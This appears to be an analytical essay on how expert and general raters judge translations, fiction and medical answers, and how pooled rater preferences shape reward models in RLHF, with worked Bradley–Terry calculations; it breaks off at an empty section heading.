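A single score doesn't show whether a rater noticed a mistranslation or just disliked the style. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors. The texts came from the 2020 round of an annual translation competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each language pair, the researchers took ten translations of the same news articles, two or three of them by people.

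Three professionals read each segment (usually a sentence) beside the original, in the context of the whole article. They highlighted up to five errors, named the type of each and decided how serious it was. Each error then added points to the segment's score:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning | 5 |
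| Minor error, such as a slightly awkward phrase | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of personal preference | 0 |

A sentence with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and the wrong style of quotation mark would score 7.1. A system's final score is the average over all segments and raters, and lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems.

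The professionals' ranking looked very different from the competition's. This table shows six of the ten Chinese-to-English versions, with each version's rank in brackets:

| Translation | Competition crowd's rank | Second crowd's score, 0–6 | Professionals' score, 0–6 | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not ranked | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 9th | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
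| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| DiDi NLP | 2nd | 4.91 (9th) | 3.95 (9th) | 5.48 (9th) |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The competition's crowd workers ranked Human B last of the nine versions they judged, while the professionals ranked it second of ten. But the crowd workers compared each version with another human translation and never saw the Chinese source, so they may have marked Human B down for wording that differed from that translation.

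The middle two columns make a fairer comparison, because a second crowd and a separate group of professionals used the same scale and saw the original beside the translation. The second crowd gave all ten versions nearly the same score, missing most of the difference between human and machine work. On average, it scored the two human translations only 0.05 points higher than the eight machine ones, while the professionals scored them 0.34 points higher. The crowd also scored about a point higher overall, which alone wouldn't change the ranking.

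A possible reason is that the machine translations were worse than the human ones mainly in accuracy. In the error marks, they lost an average of 3.75 points per segment for accuracy errors, while the human translations lost 2.44. For fluency errors, the averages were 0.59 and 0.54. A rater who went by how well the English read would have rated the machine translations almost as highly as the human ones, as the second crowd did. Taste is a poor explanation for this, because the scale's instructions were to judge whether the translation kept the meaning.

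Prejudice against machine translation is also a poor explanation. The professionals didn't know who had written what, though some may have recognised machine output and looked harder for faults. Small complaints about style would have been the easiest to add, but the penalties for minor errors were similar, at 0.74 and 0.82 points for the human translations and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the machine ones. Almost the whole gap between human and machine translations came from major errors, which are harder to invent.

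The crowd did better with English-to-German translation, where it ranked the two ordinary human versions first and second, as the professionals did. For a third human version, linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easy to check against the original. Similarly, Dunning's markers treated answers that differed from their own as mistakes.

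### How far people agree about errors

Even with the original beside them, people often mark different errors in a translation. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent sets of error marks on the same translations from the 2023 competition. The F1 score, roughly the share of one annotator's marks that match another's, was only 0.51, even when two highlighted passages counted as a match if they shared a single letter.

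When the annotators also had to agree on how serious the error was, the score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones and 0.19 for awkward phrasing. The annotators hardly ever agreed that a passage had no errors (0.10), partly because many passages were several paragraphs long.

When one annotator marks a phrase and another doesn't, the second may have missed an error or may not consider the phrase wrong. A mistranslation is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, but finding it takes knowledge and patience. Differences in scores for awkwardness seem to be more a matter of taste. Almaghout and colleagues point out that as translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly decide which system ranks higher. The best translations may therefore become nearly as hard to judge as fiction.

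### Novels in translation

A literary translation has to be faithful and work as prose. When the English is bad enough, readers can tell without seeing the original. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), creative writers and copy editors who read only the English strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's, and so did professional literary translators. The main faults in Google's paragraphs were overly literal wording and sentences that didn't fit together.

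*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published translations of 188 paragraphs from classic and recent books with the output of nine systems, including GPT-4o. Four students, most of them with degrees in linguistics, scored the translations from 0 to 6. They rated the human version higher than those of the best systems for 42.5% of the paragraphs. Professional translators, who scored a sample on the same scale, rated the human version higher in 94.4% of cases. On average, the professionals scored human translations 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, while the students scored them only 0.4 points above.

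The students did much better when they had to pick the best and worst of four or five versions, choosing the human version as the best 82.1% of the time. Part of the improvement came from ruling out ties, since a student who gave the human and machine versions the same score was counted as missing the difference. But a student choosing at random would pick the human version only 20–25% of the time, so the students clearly saw differences that their scores didn't reflect.

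The study had about one student and one professional for each language pair, and no professional for German to Chinese. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the human translation was better and judged the raters by how often they preferred it. That assumption is reasonable for published work by experienced translators, but a professional who preferred the human translation only out of loyalty to human translators would have counted as an excellent judge. The professionals also objected to counting errors in literature, because good translators sometimes deliberately leave something out or slightly change a meaning.

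Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested newer models with 15 general readers who read between 12 and 120 books a year. The readers compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions that a team of AI agents translated, reviewed and revised using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two people read the opening of each book, about 8,000 words, in both versions. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and bad phrases.

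After reading the whole openings, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. In the close reading, they preferred it in 522 of 772, too large a margin to be chance. They highlighted 101 of every 1,000 words as poor in the machine translations, compared with 43 in the human ones. The result depended heavily on the book, and for one novel both readers consistently preferred the machine translation.

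The readers couldn't reliably tell which translation was the machine's, and were right in only 17 of 30 cases. In 28 of the 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine's. They may have assumed that the better text must be human, or liked a text more because they thought a person wrote it. But because they misidentified the translations almost half the time, a bias towards human work would have done little to help the human translators. The automatic judges that Ferstler and colleagues tried all favoured the machine's translations.

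These keen readers preferred the human text in 68% of the short passages, whereas the general readers in the MFA experiment slightly preferred the prompted AI text. Passage length can't explain the difference, because the MFA excerpts were a little longer. Enthusiasm for reading might explain it, but so might the quality of the human texts, which were written by published translators here and by writers imitating someone else in the MFA experiment.

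The readers saw only the English, so their preferences don't directly measure accuracy. One reader, who hadn't seen the Polish word, preferred the machine's "violin" to the human translator's "fiddle" because it made more sense. A small follow-up, which covered only two books translated into four other languages, favoured the human translators much more strongly. Five native speakers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of them correctly identified the machine's version.

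### Attention or skill

General readers may miss errors because they know too little or don't read closely enough. If inattention is the main cause, the same readers should judge much better when the task makes them read closely.

In Ferstler and colleagues' study, close reading only slightly increased the preference for human translation, from 63% of whole-excerpt comparisons to 68% of close ones. The preference was statistically significant only in the close reading, mostly because there were 772 choices instead of 30. The two readers of each book also agreed more often when they read closely. They preferred the same whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books (40%), but agreed on 64% of the short passages. If they had chosen independently, with the human version winning 68% of the time, they would have agreed on about 56%.

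The students in Zhang and colleagues' study marked every error in the translations as well as scoring them, which should have forced them to pay attention. By their error marks, the human version came out ahead for 42.7% of the paragraphs, almost exactly the same share as when they gave a single score. Looking for errors didn't help them judge the translations, although comparing the versions directly did.

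Professionals lost their preference for the more accurate translation when Läubli and colleagues showed them sentences without the rest of the article, so good judgement depends partly on what the task lets the rater see. But Freitag and colleagues showed their second crowd and their professionals the same texts in the same layout, and the crowd still missed most of the difference. The professionals may also have worked more carefully, but they mainly found mistranslations, and a rater has to know both languages well to recognise those.

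### Medical answers

Medical writing has the same kind of hidden error. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025), someone asked whether stress can cause a retinal detachment. Claude 3 answered that it can indirectly, by raising the pressure inside the eye. The explanation sounds sensible but scored 1 out of 10 for accuracy, the lowest possible mark.

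The question was one of 20 that viewers left in Portuguese on a Brazilian YouTube channel about eye disease. Four chatbots from early 2024 and a group of retina specialists answered them. Two other specialists scored the answers without being told who wrote them. ChatGPT-4's answers had a median accuracy score of 9 and the specialists' had 8, a small but statistically significant difference.

The chatbots' lead doesn't mean that the judges fell for smooth prose. A standard formula based on word and sentence length estimated that readers would need more than 17 years of schooling for ChatGPT's answers and about 13 for the doctors'. Some of the doctors' answers were also careless. One viewer was worried about an elderly father who had bleeding in his eyes and kept stopping his laser treatment because it hurt. The reply suggested a consultation and asked the viewer to share the channel's videos.

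The judges usually recognised which answers came from a machine, yet they scored most of the chatbots above their own colleagues. If prejudice against machine writing had driven their scores, they would have scored the chatbots lower. Doctors may care less than novelists about who wrote a text, or clear differences in accuracy may outweigh any dislike. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only two judges and their scores agreed only moderately.

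Bulla and colleagues didn't ask patients to score the answers, so their results can't show whether patients would have believed the answer about stress. To test that, researchers could give patients and doctors the same answers, some correct and some with a planted error. If doctors gave the answers with errors lower scores for accuracy and patients didn't, the patients would lack the knowledge to judge.

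### Knowing the subject and knowing the language

Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, had 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars each read two pairs of German essays on medical topics. A medical student had written one essay in each pair, and ChatGPT-3.5, now long out of date, had written the other from the same title and outline. Both groups graded the essays and said which ones they thought ChatGPT had written.

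Both groups recognised the machine's essay about equally often, the medical experts in 72% of cases and the humanities scholars in 65%. They mostly relied on features of the writing, especially repetition and a lack of coherence. Knowing more about an essay's topic didn't help them recognise it.

The groups differed more in their grades. The humanities scholars graded ChatGPT's language higher than the students', but the medical experts didn't. So people who study texts for a living were more willing to reward smooth prose in a field they didn't know. They still graded the students' essays higher for scientific quality, and one remarked that an essay had smooth, fluent transitions but that they "haven't learned anything" from it. Without knowing the subject, a good reader can notice that a text is empty, but not that a plausible statement in it is false.

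The experts gave 187 reasons for their decisions. Only three concerned errors of content, and all three came from medical experts. This fits the idea that finding false claims takes subject knowledge, but three remarks are very few. The experts were trying to identify machine-written text rather than find mistakes, and they had been told not to do extensive research. Doru and colleagues also didn't report how many errors the essays contained, so ChatGPT may have made few mistakes, or the medical experts may have overlooked many.

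## Whether an unskilled rater can learn, be helped or find a better judge

The humanities scholars who graded essays on medicine could have studied the subject, asked a doctor for notes or left the grading to a doctor. General readers who judge prose have similar options. These should bring their choices closer to those of skilled raters if they only lack skill, but readers who want something else from a text may learn to notice what a novelist notices and still choose as they did before.

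### Short lessons in spotting machine text

Much of the research on training readers has taught them to tell human writing from machine writing. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) first tested 780 untrained crowd workers on short stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2. With GPT-3 they were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In one GPT-3 story, a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son. A reader took this as a sign of a human author because they thought a machine wouldn't understand it.

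Another 1,170 people then had one of three short lessons before judging GPT-3's texts. Some read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Others guessed who wrote three practice texts and saw the answer, with an explanation, after each guess. The rest did the same with three pairs of texts. Accuracy was 52% after the written advice, 55% after the single texts and 53% after the pairs. Only the lesson with single texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers combined the results for stories, news and recipes.

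The practice texts changed what people looked at more than how well they judged. In a sample of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%. People also became more certain. The share of answers they marked as "definitely" human or machine rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points.

Longer practice works better. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a text and the other was written by GPT-4o. People who saw the right answer after every pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Their odds of choosing correctly rose by about 5% with each new pair. How often they used AI in daily life made no measurable difference.

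Readers found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, yet they tended to assume that a human had written the easier passage. Without feedback, their odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed easier as when GPT-4o's did. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4, so feedback only partly corrected the assumption. It did more to bring readers' confidence in line with their accuracy. When they felt most certain, readers with feedback were usually right, while those without it were wrong more than half the time.

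### From recognising a machine to judging prose

A reader who has learned that GPT-4o writes more smoothly than most people still doesn't know whether a smooth passage is good. The lesson could even make a reader who dislikes machine authorship a worse judge, because they would recognise it more often and mark down more texts for it. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Milička and colleagues tested whether training changed which texts people thought were better.

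Research on logic puzzles gives better evidence that learning a skill improves judgement. In the last of their 1999 studies, Kruger and Dunning taught some students to solve one type of puzzle. The weakest of these students then became much better at telling which of their earlier answers were wrong. But the puzzles had a rule that a short lesson could teach, and there are few such rules for writing good prose.

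A feedback experiment on quality would also need correct answers. Researchers could supply them for mistranslations, or for stories in which they had planted contradictions. For most fiction, the "correct" answer would be the text that skilled raters chose. If general readers practised on 50 pairs and then agreed with the MFA writers much more often, they might have learned to notice when a simile doesn't work, or only that these writers dislike similes. To find out, researchers could test them on passages with similes that the MFA writers admire. Readers who had only learned to avoid similes would reject these passages too.

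### Seeing two texts side by side

Raters may need a standard of comparison more than training. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 story prompts from Reddit. For each prompt, they used two story openings of at most 150 words, one by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2. Crowd workers and three English teachers scored the openings from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

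Some crowd workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2's, and some saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side. The teachers scored all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's, without knowing that a machine had written them. The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored on average. Its first column of figures combines three groups of crowd workers who rated the human stories on different days.

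| Quality | Crowd workers, one story at a time | Crowd workers, side by side | Teachers, one story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Crowd workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished GPT-2's stories from the human ones. When they saw the two side by side, they saw a difference about two thirds as large as the teachers did in everything but grammar, where there was almost no difference to see. Karpinska and colleagues think that people become more generous as they read one incoherent story after another, and that seeing a human story alongside reminds them what a coherent one looks like.

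The same explanation may account for some of the teachers' advantage, because each teacher read both sets of stories, while crowd workers in the separate groups read only one. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reversed the order so that teachers read GPT-2's stories first, and they still clearly preferred the human ones on everything except grammar. The order therefore doesn't explain their preference, but having seen both sets still might.

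The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. About 42% of the crowd's ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Hiring teachers to rate 200 stories cost $187.50, not much more than the $144 for crowd workers.

Seeing texts side by side may help people tell human writing from AI writing, but it doesn't always help much. In Chein, Martinez and Barone's *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024), 187 people identified the source of 57% of the texts they saw alone, but picked out the human comment in 78% of side-by-side pairs. The pairs were social media comments and the single texts were not, so the comments may have been easier to judge. Milička and colleagues' readers also saw pairs, and those without feedback did little better than chance.

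When two texts are side by side, readers can see how they differ, but they still have to know which differences matter. GPT-2 often strayed from the prompt, and if the prompt asked for a story about dentists, anyone could tell which of two stories was off topic. Current models rarely make such obvious mistakes. In the MFA experiment, general readers compared texts in pairs and still slightly preferred the prompted AI ones, so pairwise comparison may already have given them most of the help it can.

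Another approach is to ask general readers only about what they can judge. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, cites a finding that crowd workers struggle to judge whether a text is useful or repetitive but can judge some other qualities. A company could leave the difficult questions to experts, though it would first have to find out which questions are difficult for each kind of writing.

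### Help from a critic or a debate

A critic can point out faults that a rater would miss. AI researchers have studied this kind of help because they expect models' work to become harder for people to check as the models improve. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of short passages. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Finding flaws in a summary is fairly close to judging writing, but raters can check many of those flaws, such as a missing fact, against the original passage.

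Other experiments used questions with known answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The questions tested what happened in the stories, not how well they were written.

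It's harder to know whether such help would improve judgements of prose, because a fluent critic can find fault with anything. A model could complain that the Kessler's passage never introduces Dale and has no proper ending. A general reader might find this more convincing than the complaint that the other passage would fit any shop in any town. Models may also have the same weaknesses as the raters they help. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, the automatic judges all favoured the machine's translations, while the human readers tended to prefer the other translations.

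Researchers could test a critic by giving some readers sound criticisms, written by skilled raters, and giving others equally fluent criticisms of faults that aren't there. If both kinds changed readers' minds equally often, the readers would be responding to persuasion. If only the sound criticisms changed their minds, they would be recognising real faults once someone had pointed them out.

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested people as writers rather than as judges of writing. They built a tool around a rubric, which is a table of criteria with a description of each level of performance. A language model scores a draft on each criterion, explains why the score isn't higher and suggests changes. Among 48 people, drafts improved more with this tool than with a plain rubric or ordinary written feedback from a model. A model also scored the results, although Bai and colleagues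 checked its scores against those of human experts. The writers may have learned something about good prose, or they may just have accepted good suggestions.

The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study also thought a standard rubric would have made their ratings easier. A rubric tells raters what to look for, but writing a good one takes someone who already knows that. Bai and colleagues note that people without expertise often write vague criteria and poorly defined levels. With a rubric based on "flow" and "clear structure", raters would only reward what general readers already tend to reward.

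### Choosing between experts

Suppose that two critics disagree about a story and a general reader can't tell which of them is right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to trust. The paper lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with them
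3. what other experts think of their competence, including qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their record of being right in the past

Novices often can't assess an expert's arguments directly, because checking the premises takes expertise. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Quick and smooth answers are much weaker evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can also give them. A reader who is too easily impressed by polish in a story could also trust a critic too much for sounding polished.

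A judge's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Professional writers compete with language models for work, so they have a reason to prefer human prose, and a company that sells a model has a reason to prefer the model's. A reader should be a little wary of both, although neither interest proves that a particular judgement is wrong.

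Goldman considers an expert's past record potentially the best evidence. Novices can check some of that record without the expert's knowledge, because some claims become easier to check with time. Only someone who knows astronomy can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Car owners who know nothing about engines can likewise tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. An expert who keeps getting such things right probably knows something that other people don't.

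This method suits people whose expertise consists of knowing truths, and Goldman sets aside people whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists. A judge of prose uses knowledge to spot that a narrator knows something they couldn't have seen, but uses something more like a musician's skill to hear that a sentence is one beat too long.

### Whether writing is a cognitive island

Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise the experts. Novices can't use track records in such a field, because they can't test the experts' results themselves and no other field they can test depends on those results. Particle physics is not an island. Few people can check its theories, but nuclear engineers rely on them, and anyone can see that a reactor works. Nguyen thinks aesthetics is probably an island, since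 nothing outside it seems to depend on whether a jazz critic is right.

An unskilled rater can check some judgements about writing. If an editor says that a set of assembly instructions is confusing, the rater can watch ten people try to build the bookcase. In fiction, if an editor notices that a character's dead brother phones her in chapter nine, any reader can turn back to the funeral to confirm the mistake. Regularly finding such faults shows that a judge reads closely, but not that they can tell a lively narrative voice from a dull one.

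An unskilled rater will find it hard to test independently whether someone else is a better judge of writing. Sales measure what people buy, so a publisher who predicts bestsellers is an expert in general readers' tastes, but not necessarily in writing quality. Prizes depend on the approval of other judges, whose skill would also need testing. Hume's test, whether admiration for a work lasts, takes generations.

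A quicker test would be to have judges predict how a reader's opinion will change. A critic might predict that someone who enjoys a cheerful AI poem today will be bored by the tenth one like it, but will still enjoy rereading a certain human poem. The reader could check this within a month using only their own taste. If the critic were usually right about many different readers, that would be a track record of the kind Goldman describes. It would show that the critic knows how taste develops, though it would not prove that the later taste is better.

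A complete novice may be helpless in a domain where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, but most people who need advice already know a little. Nguyen gives the example of a friend who points out details in artworks that the viewer hadn't noticed but sees at once are important. After this has happened several times, the viewer has good reason to think the friend sees more.

Most general readers are in this position with prose. A critic might tell them that the first hardware store passage would work for any shop. They can check this by replacing "hardware store" with "bakery" and "tools" with "bread" and seeing that hardly anything else needs to change. If the critic's other remarks also hold up, readers can reasonably give some weight to the critic's opinion about a rhythm they can't hear. A pleasing argument can also feel insightful, so remarks that readers can test against the text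 should count for more.

Nguyen worries mainly that people's mistakes will affect whom they trust. Someone who believes that good prose is always smooth will admire critics who praise smooth prose. The critics' agreement will strengthen the belief, which the reader will then use to choose the next critic. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to someone honest and careful. It could also happen to a company. OpenAI favoured applicants whose judgements matched those of its researchers, which works well if the researchers are good judges but otherwise selects people who share their mistakes.

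For the same reason, Nguyen doubts that an island can have a qualification that everyone accepts. People with different tastes will choose different experts, so they can't settle a dispute by appealing to a panel. A reader who loves fast-moving fantasy novels has little reason to accept that an MFA qualifies someone to judge them.

### What agreement among skilled raters is worth

The trained writers in the MFA experiment agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. This may be evidence of knowledge, because people who see the same fault will make the same choice, but it may also come from having had the same teachers, whether or not those teachers were right.

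According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Suppose a reader has no idea which of two stories is better, and three judges, each right 70% of the time, all choose story A. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that A is better is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them always copy the third, the chance is still only 70%. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. With two judges, suppose the second agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong. When they agree, they are right 78% of the time (0.63/0.81), compared with 84% for two independent judges.

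The trained writers judged the texts separately, so they weren't copying one another. But they could still share a mistake if they learned it from the same books and teachers. Even their agreement about particular lines doesn't show that they're right, because students taught to dislike endings that explain the point will all object to the same ending.

Agreement can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3's texts, the group that agreed most was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is a mild example, because even that group's agreement was only slightly above chance, at 0.11 on a scale like kappa's.

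Karpinska and colleagues' teachers provide a little evidence on the other side. All three were trained to teach English as a foreign language, yet they had around zero agreement on how likable the stories were, compared with 0.54 on whether GPT-2's stories were relevant to the prompt, which they could check. Their similar professional background evidently didn't make them like the same stories, but it may have been the wrong background, because language teachers learn to correct essays and don't all study fiction.

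Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 stories whose grammar, coherence or relevance they had scored very differently. They reached agreement on about 80%. Sometimes a teacher had made a mistake, and sometimes one lacked general knowledge needed to understand the story. Most of the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. Judges who change their scores for reasons like these are doing more than repeating what they learned, though in a pair, one may also give way to the other.

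A better test would use skilled raters whose training had little in common, such as American MFA graduates, newspaper editors, romance novelists and critics from other countries. Each would mark the faults in the same passages without knowing who wrote them or talking to the other raters. If the groups marked the same contradictions and empty sentences but different similes, a general reader could rely on any group to find the contradictions and empty sentences, and would only have to decide whose taste in similes to follow.

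## What unskilled raters' preferences do to a trained model

When a reader prefers the smoother of two stories and a company records that choice as preference data, the choice can affect how a model writes for everyone. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how training turns choices into rewards.

### The formula behind most reward models

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every text a reward, *r*, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards affects how often raters choose each text. If *d* is the reward of text A minus the reward of text B, the probability that a rater chooses A is:

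exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When the rewards are equal, raters choose A 50% of the time. They choose A 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2.

Training infers rewards from raters' choices. If raters choose A over B with frequency *p*, the best-fitting difference between A's reward and B's is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The trained writers chose the prompted AI texts 27% of the time, which gives a difference of −0.99.

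Noise makes the difference smaller. Liu and colleagues model a rater who considers some pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Suppose the trained writers had flipped a coin for 40% of the pairs. They would have chosen the human text 63.8% of the time instead of 73% (0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%), and its lead would have shrunk from 0.99 to 0.57. More coin flips would shrink the lead further, but the human text would stay ahead unless the writers flipped a coin every time. Collecting more votes would also make its lead clearer. (Half the coin flips agree with the choice the writer would have made anyway, so this example changes 20% of the choices. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many real datasets.)

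A bias that raters share can reverse which text has the higher reward. Suppose every rater adds 1.3 to the AI text's reward because it reads smoothly. Its deficit of 0.99 becomes a lead of 0.31, and raters choose it 58% of the time, about as often as the general readers did. More votes from such raters would only make the lead more certain. The extra 1.3 is an error if the developer wants writing that trained writers admire, but not if the developer wants to please people who enjoy smooth prose.

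### A pool of trained writers and general readers

Companies often combine the choices of many raters, so the result depends on who is in the pool. Take one pair of texts, and suppose that trained writers choose the AI text 27% of the time and general readers 57%, as they did on average in the MFA experiment. If *g* is the general readers' share of the pool, the AI text's expected share of the votes is:

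0.27 × (1 − *g*) + 0.57 × *g* = 0.27 + 0.30*g*

The AI text's share of preferences passes 50% when *g*, the share of general readers among the raters, is about 77%. At that point the reward model learns to score the two texts equally, although neither group thinks they are equally good. If *g* is higher, the model learns to score the AI text above the other.

In a pool that is 90% general readers, the AI text gets 54% of the votes, which gives it a reward 0.16 higher than the human text's (ln(0.54/0.46)). The AI text has a 54% chance of winning if the company asks one rater, 79% if it asks 101, and over 99% if it asks 1,001. Adding raters would make the company more confident in the label, even though the trained writers preferred the human text by nearly three to one.

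The next stage of training enlarges even a small lead like 0.16. In RLHF, the developer usually trains the model to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The number β sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal solution, each text's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β). When β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in how often the model produces each kind of text.

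Suppose the original model writes in the AI text's style half the time and in the human text's style the other half. If β is 0.1, the results for different pools are:

| General readers in the pool | Votes for the AI text | Its lead in reward | Outputs in its style after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −0.99 | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 70% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
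| 90% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 100% | 57% | 0.28 | 94% |

With β at 1, the last column would match the votes, so an option preferred 54% of the time would make up 54% of the outputs. But developers usually set β well below 1. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and reward models make mistakes, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

The reward model also scores texts that nobody has rated, using features that winning texts had in common. If stories that end by stating their theme won slightly more often, other stories with such endings will get slightly higher rewards, and training will make these endings more common. A general reader may like such an ending once without wanting it on every story, but a rater comparing two stories can't see that the model now ends most of its stories this way.

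### Raters who are good at different things

If a company knew which raters to trust on which questions, it could avoid some of these problems. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add this to the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the difference in reward by a number for the rater's reliability, *c*:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c* × *d*))

A rater whose *c* is 0 chooses at random, however different the texts are, while one with a large *c* nearly always picks the better text. Each rater's *c* varies from question to question. A nurse might have a high *c* when comparing two leaflets about wound care and a low one when comparing two sonnets. Ordinary RLHF treats all the choices as if they came from one person. The "expertise problem" is to decide which pairs to ask about and whom to ask when the training program has no direct measure of anyone's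 *c*.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated raters on two tasks that didn't involve language, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Each rater was most reliable in one range of situations and less reliable further from it, so for some comparisons no rater was a good judge.

When the program picked raters at random, the walking figure scored 259 on average by the end of training. When it asked the most reliable rater for each comparison, the average was 890. For the pole, the average was 396 with random raters and 756 with the most reliable ones, but results varied so much between the five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

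Another test used only pairs of similar situations, so that both would fall within one rater's expertise. The walking score rose again, to 950, but the pole score fell to 580, possibly because the program learned little from pairs that were nearly the same. A method that favoured both similar pairs and pairs for which the program's predictions were uncertain scored 939 for walking and 794 for the pole.

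The experiments gave the program each rater's exact reliability, which no company knows about real people. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating it from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. A company could also check raters against an expert, but Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of four real datasets, the expert would have to recheck 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to tell a careful rater from a careless one with reasonable confidence. The number is so high because most of the pairs are close. A company that could afford this for every rater could have the experts do the rating instead.

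For prose, a bigger limitation is that all four simulated raters had the same preferences. The unreliable ones made random mistakes, but none consistently preferred the worse option, so the model includes noise but not the bias that general readers may have.

Noise can still lead to bias if raters judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose that substance is worth 1 and polish 0.5, and that raters judge polish with a *c* of 1 but substance with a *c* of only 0.3. From pairs that differ in just one of these qualities, the reward model will learn that polish is worth 0.5 and substance only 0.3. It will then score a polished text with no substance 0.2 higher than a substantial text with no polish, although the substantial text is better by 0.5. This happens because raters make more random mistakes about substance, even though none of them prefers polish to substance.

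### Errors that confidence hides

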